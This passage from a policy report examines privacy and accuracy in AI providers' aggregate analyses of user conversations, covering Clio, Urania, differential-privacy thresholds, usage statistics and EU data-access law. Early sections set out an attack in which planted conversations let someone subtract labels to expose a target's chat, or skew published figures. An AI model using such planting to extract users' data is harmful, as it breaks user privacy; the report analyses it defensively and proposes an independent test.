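Exactly one conversation showed high frustration. If Anthropic had withheld two categories, the reader would learn only their combined total. Rounding would also help in a larger cluster. With 10,000 conversations and percentages rounded to whole numbers, the withheld category could contain anywhere from zero to about 200 of them.

Anthropic doesn't treat a recovered count as a harm unless it leads to one of the four harms on its list. That seems fair when the reader knows nothing about the 100 people, but a reader with outside information can sometimes use subtraction to learn something about an individual. In an example from the EDPB, a company reveals that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that the five on one team together earn €480,000, so the sixth must earn €70,000.

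Planted conversations could provide the same kind of outside information. An attacker who wrote 49 of a cluster's 50 conversations would have a good idea of how the model labelled those 49, and could subtract those labels to find the label on the last one. This attack needs no hidden instructions, so training models to ignore them wouldn't prevent it.

### Whether anyone would bother

Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical. It reveals the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what the researchers were studying. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample, form a large enough cluster, and get past both the automated check and the human reviewers. Anthropic thinks this is far too much work for the chance to influence a few general descriptions.

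Annamalai and colleagues argue that wider access gives attackers a motive. As long as only employees can see the results, an outside attacker needs one of them to read the descriptions, but once a company publishes its clusters, the attacker can read them directly. Anthropic hopes to expand the programme, and if it runs studies regularly, attackers could also plant conversations continuously without having to guess the study dates.

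Planting chats regularly would be easier to notice, though. Thousands of similar medical chats from many accounts would look much like the spam network that Clio helped find. The attacker could vary the wording but not the meaning, since the chats have to end up in the same cluster. Anthropic's safety staff would still have to look for this pattern and remove the chats before each study.

In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines, writing as Ted, calls the attack a clever version of one that specialists have known for decades. He thinks Anthropic should have considered it from the start. He concedes that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic probably wasn't publishing the results and because sampling gives some protection. The first reason doesn't apply to the pilot data, which Anthropic has published. Desfontaines sells advice on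 privacy technology, so he benefits if companies adopt stricter methods.

Both sides also have a stake in the findings. Kairouz works for Google Research, which developed Urania, and the paper found that Urania resisted the attack better than Clio did. Anthropic arranged the Imperial audit, wrote the threat model and reported the outcome. Outsiders can check some of each side's work because Annamalai and colleagues released their code and Anthropic released its clusters.

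Anthropic has the better argument about large, occasional studies whose dates it keeps secret until afterwards. A jealous former partner is unlikely to run thousands of accounts for a 1 in 20,000 chance of learning something. Its argument is much weaker for small or frequent reports whose timing and subject an attacker can predict, which are the kind employers get.

### A test that would settle it

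To resolve the disagreement, someone would have to try the attack on Anthropic's real system, with fictional people as the targets. An independent body could invent several thousand users and have each one discuss a made-up secret with Claude from an ordinary account. A separate team of attackers would know a few facts about each user and plant conversations over several months. Anthropic would then run a normal study. Its reviewers would not know which conversations were fake, and the attackers would see only the published clusters.

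Most of the invented users would never enter the sample, so the attackers could have a low success rate just because their targets were missing from it. The testers should therefore also do a run in which Anthropic deliberately includes every target. If the attackers identified none of 300 included targets, the true success rate would probably be below 1%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 included targets, again with none identified. A third run, with only 1,000 conversations, would test whether the safeguards work for reports on a single company.

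Both sides should agree beforehand on what counts as a success and commit to publishing the result. If the attackers succeeded even when they had to rely on ordinary sampling, Anthropic would have strong reason to add noise or stop publishing free-text descriptions. If they failed in all three runs, that would be much better evidence for wider sharing than the Imperial audit is, although someone might still invent a better attack later.

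## Whether formal privacy hides the harms that safety work looks for

If attackers succeeded in that test, Anthropic could switch to differential privacy, which limits leaks even when someone plants conversations. But it works partly by obscuring small groups, and safety staff are often looking for one. How much they would miss depends heavily on ε, the number that sets how much a release can reveal.

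### How large a group has to be

In the simplest private system that discovers its own topics, each user counts towards one topic. Software adds random noise to each topic's count and publishes the topic only if the noisy count is above a threshold, T.

Adding noise to the counts wouldn't be enough to protect privacy. *A Unifying Privacy Analysis Framework for Unknown Domain Algorithms in Differential Privacy* (Rogers, 2023) gives the example of a list of popular words typed in emails. If one person has typed their name and Social Security number as a single word, the word's appearance on the list reveals both, however noisy its count is. So the threshold has to keep out almost every topic that only one person raised.

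The usual noise, called Laplace noise, exceeds a positive number t with probability ½e^(−εt). A topic with one user gets through if the noise is more than T − 1, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of that happening. So

½e^(−ε(T − 1)) = δ

and therefore

T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

If δ is one in a million, the logarithm is about 13.1. The threshold is then about 14 users when ε is 1, 132 when ε is 0.1, and 329 when ε is 0.04.

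Suppose 20 abusive accounts are asking for help with the same new kind of fraud, and nobody else is. The table shows the chance that their topic appears in a single release.

| ε | Threshold | Chance with the textbook method | Best chance with any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 132 | 7 in a million | 61 in a million |
| 0.04 | 329 | 2 in a million | 30 in a million |

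The last column uses a limit that Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially private partition selection*, proved for systems that take topic names from the data and count each user once. A topic with no users can't appear. Each extra user can multiply the chance of its appearing by at most e^ε and add at most δ, so for a small group of n users the chance is at most

δ · (e^(nε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

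When ε is 0.1, a topic discussed by 20 users has almost no chance of appearing. Even the best method needs about 109 users to show a topic half the time. If δ is 0, a topic that no one named beforehand can't appear, however many users discuss it.

In *Almost differential privacy*, Damien Desfontaines, blogging as Ted, describes the same loss in a survey of favourite colours, where "ultramarine", an answer only one person gave, drops out of the results. He says this often isn't a big problem because rare answers are more likely to be meaningless, but in safety work a rare answer may be the one that matters.

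Formal privacy doesn't necessarily hide more than a minimum group size does, although a strict setting hides far more. The Gemini image study dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations as an extra precaution. That rule would always hide a ring that had sent 20, while a private release with an ε of 1 would almost always show it.

### Why Urania has no single threshold

These figures come from a textbook method. The limit in the table doesn't apply directly to clusters in Google's Urania, because its engineers choose the cutoff for cluster sizes and the system can publish a description of an empty cluster.

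The ring could still disappear if its 20 conversations fell into a cluster with 130 harmless questions about banking, whose keywords would outnumber its own. If the fraud had a new name, that name would also have to be on the keyword list. Under the settings described earlier, a word needed a noisy count above 66 to get onto the list, so a word from only 20 conversations would make it about 4 times in 100,000.

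Urania's tests also suggest that noise may remove some kinds of conversation more than others. Between the two weakest privacy settings, the number of clusters fell by 11%, but the share of topics found fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering step systematically excludes certain conversations, though their tests couldn't show which. A safety team would need to know which conversations are excluded before relying on the results.

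### A weekly report for a year

A company would probably want to look for harm more than once. Suppose it publishes a report every week with an ε of 0.1. Both ε and δ add up across releases, so for someone who uses the assistant every week, the total ε after a year is

52 × 0.1 = 5.2

In the worst case, Luis could go from 10% sure that Dana's chats were in the data to 95% sure. If each report covers only that week's new chats, each chat appears in only one report, so its ε is still 0.1. The company could truthfully advertise that 0.1 even though Dana's own protection weakened every week.

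To keep the total for the year at an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the company could divide both by 52. Each weekly threshold would then be about 889 users. Rogers recommends tracking losses with a related measure, concentrated differential privacy, and his formulas also allow bell-curve noise. With this accounting, and with δ split evenly between the thresholds and the accounting, the weekly threshold falls to about 223. In *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*, Harrison and Manurangsi (2026) improve on bell-curve noise for systems that publish a topic's name without its count.

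The ring would still be far too small to appear. The company could find smaller groups by using the whole allowance on a single report at the end of the year, which could show any topic with more than about 14 users, but by then the fraud might have been running for months.

### Protecting a conversation or a person

The ring is much easier to see if the system protects conversations instead of people. If each account sends ten messages in separate chats, the topic has 200 conversations and appears 99.9% of the time, even when ε is 0.1. But if one person has 200 chats about their divorce, that topic would appear just as reliably, even though nobody else had raised it.

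Protecting each user as a whole fixes this but has a drawback. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* points out that someone with many conversations can affect Urania's cluster centres as well as the counts in several clusters. Its method limits each user's total contribution before adding noise. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection as an open problem, while Calliope's engineers can choose which unit to protect.

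People talk about more than one thing, so a limit may still let each user count towards several topics. If the limit is five, a total ε of 1 has to cover all five, and the textbook threshold rises from 14 users to about 75. The ring of 20, which was almost certain to appear before, now has about a 9 in a million chance of appearing. Harrison and Manurangsi prove that once users can contribute to several groups, in general no single method does best on every dataset.

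Privacy protections for conversations also leave out information that investigators need. Tucker-Ray and colleagues couldn't tell whether a Gemini user had come back for a second conversation. Data like theirs can't show whether 200 similar requests came from 200 curious people or one spammer.

### What the guarantee leaves exposed

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about large groups, including companies. Suppose 500 engineers at a car maker ask an assistant about a battery the company hasn't announced. That topic is large enough to appear at every setting in the table, and a competitor could learn about the battery without learning anything about any particular engineer.

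A system could treat the whole company as one user, but the noise would then have to hide 500 people. With an ε of 1, the textbook threshold for every topic would rise to about 7,061 users. Clio's privacy check is more practical because it is meant to reject descriptions that could identify a particular organisation. Tamkin and colleagues warn that aggregate data could also reveal sensitive facts about a community without exposing any one member. A company using differential privacy would therefore still need a person or a model to read the descriptions before it published them.

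The provider also keeps the original conversations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't address the risks of collecting so much data in one place or sending it to another company's model. Anyone who stole the conversations would get everything, however much noise the company had added to its reports.

### Small languages

The same noise distorts the counts for small groups more. Suppose 0.15% of the users of every language show signs of suicidal planning, the share OpenAI found among ChatGPT's users. A language with 200 million users would have 300,000 people in that group, and one with 50,000 users would have 75. When ε is 0.1, the noise changes each count by 10 on average, which is a negligible error for the first group and a 13% error for the second.

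If the system has to discover the topic separately in each language, the second group has only about a 0.16% chance of appearing, because 75 is well below the threshold of 132. A reader could easily take the missing topic as a sign that the problem doesn't exist in that language.

Some of the loss comes from ordinary design choices. The published instructions for Urania's first step tell the model to ignore any conversation that isn't in English. Tucker-Ray and colleagues had a worldwide sample but ranked countries on a feature only where more than 100 conversations had it. Cautious rules like this make individual figures more reliable but leave out the places outsiders already know least about.

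### Why a ban can't be private

Safety staff eventually have to act against particular accounts. Under a fair process, an account should be very likely to be banned if it has sent abusive messages and very unlikely to be banned if it has sent nothing, but an ε small enough to protect the account doesn't allow such a large difference in probability.

Suppose a system bans 90% of abusive accounts. If ε is 1, the definition requires

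0.9 ≤ e · p + δ

where p is the chance of banning the same account if it had never sent a message. So p must be at least 33%. When ε is 0.1, it must be at least 81%. A system that private could catch most abusers only by also banning a huge number of people at random. An ε of 10 would allow p to be as low as about 0.004%, but a guarantee that loose would do almost nothing to hide what the account had done.

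Whoever bans an account has to know how it was used. The decision can still be private in relation to everyone else, and the company can publish a noisy count of its bans.

### Larger samples

Defenders of formal privacy can reply that companies have far more data than these examples assume. The threshold is a number of people, not a share of users, so more data makes a widespread but uncommon harm easier to find. Anthropic's rate of election misuse, 0.002%, was about five conversations in its sample of 250,000. The same rate in 100 million conversations would be about 2,000, well above even the threshold of 329.

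This works for harms that become more numerous as the sample grows, but not for the ring, which has 20 accounts however many other people use the assistant. Analysing every conversation at least ensures that none of the 20 is left out, but it gives up the extra privacy of random sampling.

### Questions chosen in advance

Targeted yes-or-no questions are more useful to staff investigating the fraud ring. If staff choose in advance to ask how many accounts sought help with this kind of fraud, the topic's name reveals nothing about the data, so the system can publish a noisy count without a threshold, and δ can be 0.

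If the staff investigated whenever the noisy count was above 10, then with an ε of 1 they would almost never miss the ring or raise a false alarm. With an ε of 0.1, they would miss the ring 18% of the time, and when there was no ring they would raise a false alarm 18% of the time. That is poor, but an 82% chance of detecting the ring is far better than 7 in a million. With an ε of 0.04, both error rates would be about 34%, which is little better than guessing.

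Each extra question uses some of the total ε, so the staff can't ask about every crime they can think of. They will also miss crimes they don't think to ask about. For example, Tucker-Ray and colleagues ranked the artists people mentioned in image requests by starting with 200 names popular in Google searches. That method could show that Rembrandt came first, but it couldn't discover an artist who wasn't on the list.

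Chen and colleagues try to combine the two approaches in SHIP, which first searches the data for categories. They acknowledge that this search can miss rare categories, especially when the total ε has to cover many attributes. A model then suggests others that the threshold may have removed. It could probably suggest most familiar frauds, but safety staff use Clio partly to find abuse that nobody has anticipated.

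### Separate systems

The best reply is that the people who investigate abuse and the people who read published statistics don't need the same system. Anthropic already runs Clio separately for safety work. It could keep those runs as they are and add differential privacy to what it publishes. Staff could still find and ban the ring, while outsiders would learn almost nothing about any one user.

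This removes most of the conflict between formal privacy and safety work, and it makes privacy a poor excuse for withholding figures on common harms. Even with an ε of 0.04, a count of 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning would be wrong by only about 25 on average.

Outsiders would still have trouble checking how well the company handles rare harms. A strictly private report would look the same if the staff missed the ring, or found it and did nothing. An independent auditor could find out only by using the internal system or its records, where access rules, not noise, protect privacy.

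The companies' threat reports are another difficulty, because they describe what particular accounts did, sometimes in detail. A company that publishes them can't also promise that everything it releases is differentially private. It would have to limit the promise to routine statistics and say openly that investigations are an exception.

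## Whether the published figures are accurate

Readers can allow for the noise added to a count to protect privacy, because the company can publish how large the noise is. Mistakes by the model that labelled the conversations are much harder to allow for. Even strict privacy noise would barely change OpenAI's count of suicidal users, but a detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's other weekly users would add about 800,000 people to the count.

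Safety staff can catch a misleading cluster by opening a few of its conversations. A health ministry or an employer can't do this, but might still close a programme or discipline a team because of the figure. Anthropic therefore warned the researchers in its pilot about how its clusters can mislead, and told them to treat cluster names and descriptions as Claude's interpretations, not as objective measurements.

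### Questions that force an answer

If Claude has to answer a question about every conversation, it will, even when a conversation contains almost nothing relevant. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might infer that somebody who asked for book recommendations dislikes it. Claude also answers on this little evidence when asked what the assistant did wrong, and those answers then look like evidence of harm.

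Suppose a health ministry wants to know how often an assistant gives dangerous medical advice, and the true rate is 200 out of 10,000 medical conversations (2%). For each conversation, the company has a model answer the question "What was the most serious problem with the assistant's advice?" Many of the answers name trivial problems, such as the reply being too long. The model describes 180 of the 200 dangerous replies as unsafe, but it also describes 1,500 of the 9,800 sound replies that way, perhaps because they didn't mention seeing a doctor. The ministry would receive a figure of 16.8%, more than eight times the true rate.

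Allowing the model to answer "no problem" would help a lot. Suppose it then catches 170 of the dangerous replies and wrongly flags 294 (3%) of the sound ones. The reported rate falls to 4.6%, which is still more than double the true rate.

The ministry could correct the figure if it knew how often the model was wrong. If p is the share of conversations flagged, s the share of dangerous ones the model catches and f the share of sound ones it wrongly flags, the true rate is

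(p − f) / (s − f) = (0.0464 − 0.03) / (0.85 − 0.03) = 2%

The estimated true rate depends heavily on f. If the ministry thought f was 2%, it would calculate a true rate of 3.2%, and if it thought f was 4%, it would calculate 0.8%. To measure f well enough, people would have to read a few thousand medical conversations, which these systems are meant to avoid.

Anthropic strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harm from forced answers. It recommends either an explicit "nothing notable" option or a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations first. Shao and colleagues screened conversations this way when they studied users' views on AI and jobs. Only 17,004 of their 250,000 conversations (6.8%) discussed the subject, and among those, about 63% of users were optimistic and 2% pessimistic. Without this screening, Claude would have had to guess users' opinions in some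 233,000 conversations where they hadn't expressed one. The result still describes only people who discussed the future of work with an AI assistant, who may well like AI more than most people do.

### Names that assume the worst

Anthropic instructs Claude that, when naming clusters, names that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". Claude also tends to report a problem when asked to look for one. Anthropic warns that, as a result, Claude may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence". Cluster names also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in the cluster, so the typical conversation is often milder.

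This bias is reasonable in a tool for safety staff, who lose more by missing abuse than by checking a harmless lead, but it is a flaw in a report whose readers see only the name. A manager who reads "Undermine supervisors' decisions" might be looking at employees who asked how to point out a mistake politely.

Judgements about the assistant's behaviour or the user's feelings need the most caution, because Anthropic's 2024 accuracy test didn't cover them. Anthropic accepts clusters as evidence of what kinds of problems occur, but not of precisely how often they occur.

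### Clusters that change between runs

Two runs of Anthropic's system on the same conversations will produce different clusters. Claude may word its summaries differently, which changes how the software groups them. Suppose one run puts 1.2% of conversations under "Write resignation letters", and a second puts 0.7% there and 0.5% under "Leave a job on good terms". If the two runs appeared in consecutive monthly reports, a newspaper could report that resignation letters had fallen by 42%, although nobody had changed their behaviour.

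Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, then using clusters to explore what each category contains. Fixed categories make comparisons much more reliable, but they can hide a subject that the company would rather not discuss. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that the companies' usage reports don't mention erotic conversations, although plenty of other evidence shows that people have them. The companies may have counted them under a heading such as "Content Creation and Communication".

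The figures can also miss topics because each conversation goes into only one cluster. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude's website and app covered several topics, or about 25,000 in a sample of 250,000. Losing Dana's question about buttercream does no harm, but a person who spends an hour on a spreadsheet and then writes that they can't go on might be counted only under spreadsheet help.

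People could also distort the figures deliberately. Anthropic judged this impractical, for much the same reasons it gave about planting conversations to expose a user. But random sampling is a weaker defence here, because it preserves proportions and the attacker doesn't need any particular person's conversation to be in the sample. If 2,000 of 100 million conversations were complaints about a drug, a rival manufacturer that planted another 2,000 would double their share in the average sample, though safety staff might notice the accounts it used.

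### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

OpenAI mostly avoids unstable clusters by sorting messages into categories it chose beforehand. Its economists and David Deming of Harvard did this in a large study of consumer use, announced in September 2025 in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. No researcher read users' messages. Software removed personal information, and language models then labelled each message's topic, whether it concerned work, and what the user was trying to do.

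About 49% of messages were "asking", which covers requests for information or advice. Another 40% were "doing", such as drafting a text or writing a program, and 11% were "expressing", such as personal reflection or play. About 30% of use was related to work.

Labelling each message separately lets one long chat count toward several categories, but a message like "make it shorter" is meaningless on its own. For the data it has released since the study, OpenAI therefore gives the model up to ten earlier messages as context. It also cuts each message to 5,000 characters.

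OpenAI tested its classifiers by comparing their labels with people's labels on WildChat conversations. This is a sensible way to test a classifier without reading customers' chats, but WildChat's users may not write like ChatGPT's. WildChat's users were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, so they were probably more technical than average. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compares WildChat, which averages 1.8 conversations per user, with the histories of 300 ChatGPT users, who averaged 461. The gap is partly by design, since those 300 each needed at least 100 conversations to take part. Still, someone with hundreds of past chats might write "same as last time, but for my sister", and a test on WildChat would include few messages like that.

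For some of the analysis, the researchers used a clean room, a secure environment that accepts only queries approved in advance, to compare people's use of ChatGPT with their education and occupation. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that the clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. This protects people in unusual jobs by leaving them out of the results. Because the researchers couldn't see individual records, they couldn't check them for errors when a result looked strange.

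The paper describes a sample of about 1.1 million conversations, whereas the announcement gives 1.5 million without explaining the difference. The study also used a separate sample of messages from a smaller group of users, so the larger number may combine the two. The discrepancy hardly affects the results. The margin of error on the 49% figure is about 0.09 percentage points with 1.1 million randomly chosen messages and 0.08 with 1.5 million. By comparison, if the classifier mislabeled 5% of the "doing" messages as "asking", the figure would move by about two points.

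The choice of users probably matters more than either. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* lists the people whose messages OpenAI removed:

- customers on business, enterprise and education plans, and those using the API
- people who were not logged in
- users under 18
- users who had opted out of training
- users whose accounts had been deleted or banned

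Most of these exclusions have good privacy reasons, but leaving out banned accounts makes misuse look rarer, and people who opt out of training may do so because they discuss more sensitive things. The percentages cover only consenting adult consumers, though most headlines didn't describe them that way.

### The AI Observatory

In August 2026, researchers from Stanford, MIT, the Data Provenance Initiative and other institutions launched the AI Observatory as an alternative to the companies' figures. *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* quotes Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, as saying "there is no independent source to corroborate" those figures. The project combines seven existing datasets of conversations that users agreed to share. Together, they contain 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and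 Grok.

The researchers found that the filter Anthropic uses to focus its economic analysis on work would drop about 48% of these conversations, which could greatly change how people appear to use AI. For example, if half of the remaining conversations were about programming, programming would make up only 26% of the total. The filter would probably also drop most of the conversations about loneliness, illness or sex, which a regulator concerned with users' safety would want to see.

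Anthropic can reply that the filter worked as intended, since an economist studying work doesn't need conversations about break-ups. It can also say that the 48% comes from conversations that don't represent Claude's own traffic. Public datasets contain more casual use, as Anthropic noted when it described the pilot, so a filter for work would remove more from them. The Observatory's conversations also date from 2023 to 2025, when the models were less capable and people used them for different things.

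Both replies are good, but they don't fully answer the Observatory's complaint. A filtered figure stays accurate as long as everyone who repeats it mentions the filter, and people often don't. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the share of Claude conversations that its filter removes.

Public collections have other gaps. According to the page for *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 conversations that people had shared through public links, such datasets tend to lag live traffic by 6 to 12 months and often leave out toxic replies. People also choose which conversations to share, and few would share one about their debts. The Observatory's data can therefore show that a company's category is too narrow, but not what the correct percentage would be.

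### Why the companies' figures differ

Even a perfect count of one company's conversations would be a poor guide to AI use in general. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude's website and app in February 2026. Coding help accounted for only 4.6% of ChatGPT requests in figures reported in October by Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. A labour ministry that relied on Claude's data would overestimate how much people use AI for programming.

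The difference comes partly from who uses each product, and perhaps partly from the product itself. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok. They argue that each product's interface shapes how people use it, and that earlier datasets lost information about the interface by keeping only the text.

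The categories differ as well. Anthropic classified 93% of Claude conversations in its June 2026 data as producing an artifact, while OpenAI classified 40% of messages as "doing". Anthropic labelled conversations and OpenAI labelled messages, and neither category was designed to match the other, so the figures don't show that Claude's users are more than twice as productive.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all matched conversations to O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs, but they used it in different ways. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows that Anthropic used O*NET's specific tasks, while Microsoft and OpenAI had a model choose the best fit from a list of broader activities. OpenAI then reported its results in even broader categories.

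The three figures below estimate how much people use AI for work. The third comes from Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel of American adults.

| Conversations studied | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer ChatGPT, mostly 2024–25 | Use related to work | About 30% |
| Gemini app and Google's AI Mode, April 2026 | Use related to work | 14% |
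| ChatGPT, US panel, July 2025–June 2026 | Work as the main subject | No more than about 10% |

The Rutgers figure for work is an upper limit, because health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten, and work ranked below it. A nurse who asks ChatGPT about a drug interaction during a shift is using it for work, but the main subject of the conversation is health. All three figures could therefore be accurate. A politician would probably quote the first to make AI look important to the economy and the third to make it look less important.

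Trends are also hard to compare. In OpenAI's October data, writing falls from 34% of requests in July 2024 to 21%. The share of messages seeking information rises to about one in five, but Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that this rise is smaller than in earlier data. When a company's releases differ on a trend, outsiders need to know whether the sample, the categories or the model that applied them changed.

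### Google's ATLAS study

The second row of the table comes from the largest of these studies, *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. Software removed personal details and separated work interactions from the rest. Gemini models then summarised each conversation, grouped the summaries and matched each group to an official list of either occupations and tasks or household activities. Google discarded any group with fewer than ten users.

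Because Google matched whole groups, one mistaken match could misplace every conversation in the group. The privacy filters may also have caused some conversations to be misclassified. They removed health information before the models saw the text, so someone's question about their diabetes could look like a question about cooking. Google still found many medical questions, so the filters evidently left some clues.

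Google checked its labels in several ways. Iscenko and colleagues tested the system on invented conversations with known categories, compared its labels with those of human raters, and asked people whether they approved of the labels. They also shuffled the order of the options, because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list. They report that the classifiers did at least as well as human experts in these tests, but warn that results for a single occupation are less certain than those for broad groups.

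The estimate that between 135 million and 260 million people a month use these products for work is doubtful even if every label is correct. It comes from applying the 14% work share to Google's user numbers, but 14% is a share of use, not of users. If everyone asked about work one time in seven, the share would be 14% and all of Google's users would be using AI for work. The share could also be 14% if a few heavy users asked all the work questions, and then far fewer than 135 million people would be involved.

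The study's most important claim for governments is that its data doesn't support predictions of mass automation of white-collar jobs. In non-routine mental work, such as creative design, attempts to hand over a whole task made up less than 10% of conversations. But the detailed analysis excludes paid use of Gemini's API, and the study leaves out Google Workspace and Antigravity, Google's coding product. A company automating its invoices would probably connect its software to Gemini through the paid API rather than paste invoices into a chat window. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that business use may be under-represented, so a finance ministry shouldn't treat the 10% as a measure of how much office work companies are automating.

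## Rules that could keep each use to its purpose

Someone can still use an accurate figure in a way that the people whose conversations it covers would never have accepted. A provider might count questions about abortion to check whether its assistant answers them safely, and a prosecutor might use the same count to choose which clinics to investigate. Preventing that would take a rule about who may ask for a count and what they may do with it.

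The table shows what each viewer can usually see at present.

| Viewer | Conversations | Labels on single conversations | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety staff | Flagged ones | Yes, traceable to accounts | Yes |
| Anthropic's researchers | No | No | Yes |
| Outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot | No | No | Yes, after review |
| Employers on Claude Enterprise | Yes, if they switch on the Compliance API | Summaries of most work sessions | Yes |
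| Advertisers on ChatGPT | No | No | Only views and clicks |
| Regulators | In an investigation | In an investigation | On demand |
| US police | With a warrant | Probably with a warrant | No clear rule |
| The public | No | No | What the provider publishes |
| Users | Their own | Rarely | What the provider publishes |

The law sets the limits for police and regulators. In most of the other rows, the provider sets them and can change them.

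### Separating safety staff from the rest of the company

A provider can give its safety staff one set of tools and everyone else another, as Anthropic does with its two versions of Clio. The provider decides who gets the safety tools, and access controls keep other staff, such as salespeople, from opening safety reports. This doesn't slow investigators down, which matters when they are tracking a spam network.

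The arrangement fails when a company decides a second purpose is close enough to the first. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) offers users a single choice that covers both improving Claude and strengthening its safeguards against scams and abuse. Someone who is willing to help catch scammers but doesn't want to help build a product can't agree to only the first.

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The contractors don't see usernames, and software removes personal information first, though OpenAI warns that it can miss uncommon identifiers. ChatGPT keeps memories about users to give them more relevant answers, but contractors rating its replies can also see a summary of those memories. The summary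 sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live.

A company could catch this drift by logging every question its staff ask about the conversations, along with the reason, and having someone outside the product and sales teams review the log. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, will move OpenAI partway toward this from January 2027. OpenAI will need a compliance department independent of its other operations and an outside audit every year, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. However, companies choose their own auditors, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

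### A legal right for researchers

Contracts like those in Anthropic's pilot limit researchers to an agreed study, but the provider picks the researchers and can decline to run another. In *Time to Deliver*, Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025) welcomed new European rules as the end of access that depended on "platforms’ goodwill or personal relationships".

Under Article 40 of the DSA, a regulator makes the decision instead. The article covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of relevant commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data to study a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections, public health or children,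 or to study what the company is doing about it. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that they may use the data only for that research. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, handles requests for ChatGPT data because OpenAI's European company is Irish.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application, though it can take longer if it explains why. If it approves the application, it sends the company a formal request and publishes a summary. The regulator can have the company send the researchers a copy of the data, or require them to work in a secure environment that gives each person a separate login and records what they do.

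The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. Commercial concerns may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. If the company still disagrees, it can ask for mediation, but the outcome doesn't bind the regulator. In Anthropic's pilot, by contrast, Anthropic's own staff had the final say over the data.

National regulators began assessing the first applications on October 29, 2025, according to Medienrat (2025), the media regulator for Belgium's German-speaking community. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

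ChatGPT now falls under these rules because the Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Its search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

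### Whether the right reaches private chats

The rules for keeping each use to its purpose are not yet settled. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the search engine designation leaves most conversations outside the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA should apply if someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not if they discuss whom to vote for.

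Three facts support this narrow reading. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT Search and ChatGPT as separate services. The Commission's examples of data that researchers may request include comments, advertising prices and records of what individuals saw, but not private conversations with a chatbot.

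Vermeulen and Lemoine note, however, that the Commission doesn't appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions when it designated the service. They also argue that the chat function could be one of the "related systems" whose risks the DSA requires OpenAI to assess. The Commission expects the list of examples to change over time.

A request for totals, such as how often ChatGPT cites unreliable sources on vaccines, looks fairly strong. A request for the text of private chats looks much weaker, because the researcher would also have to show that nothing less intrusive would be enough. As a compromise, researchers might run a system like Clio inside the secure environment and take out only the totals. The rules seem to allow this, because companies are not allowed to restrict which analytical tools researchers use.

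Regulators may be able to examine more than researchers can. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, the European Commission's investigative powers extend to any related system where applicable.

Even on a generous reading, METR's question about how much time Claude Code saves programmers probably wouldn't qualify, because saving time is not a systemic risk, and the Commission hasn't designated Claude anyway. Universities outside the EU can apply, and Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* warns that they may be in countries with weaker data protection. A secure environment in Europe would reduce that risk, since the researchers wouldn't hold a copy that a court in their own country could demand.

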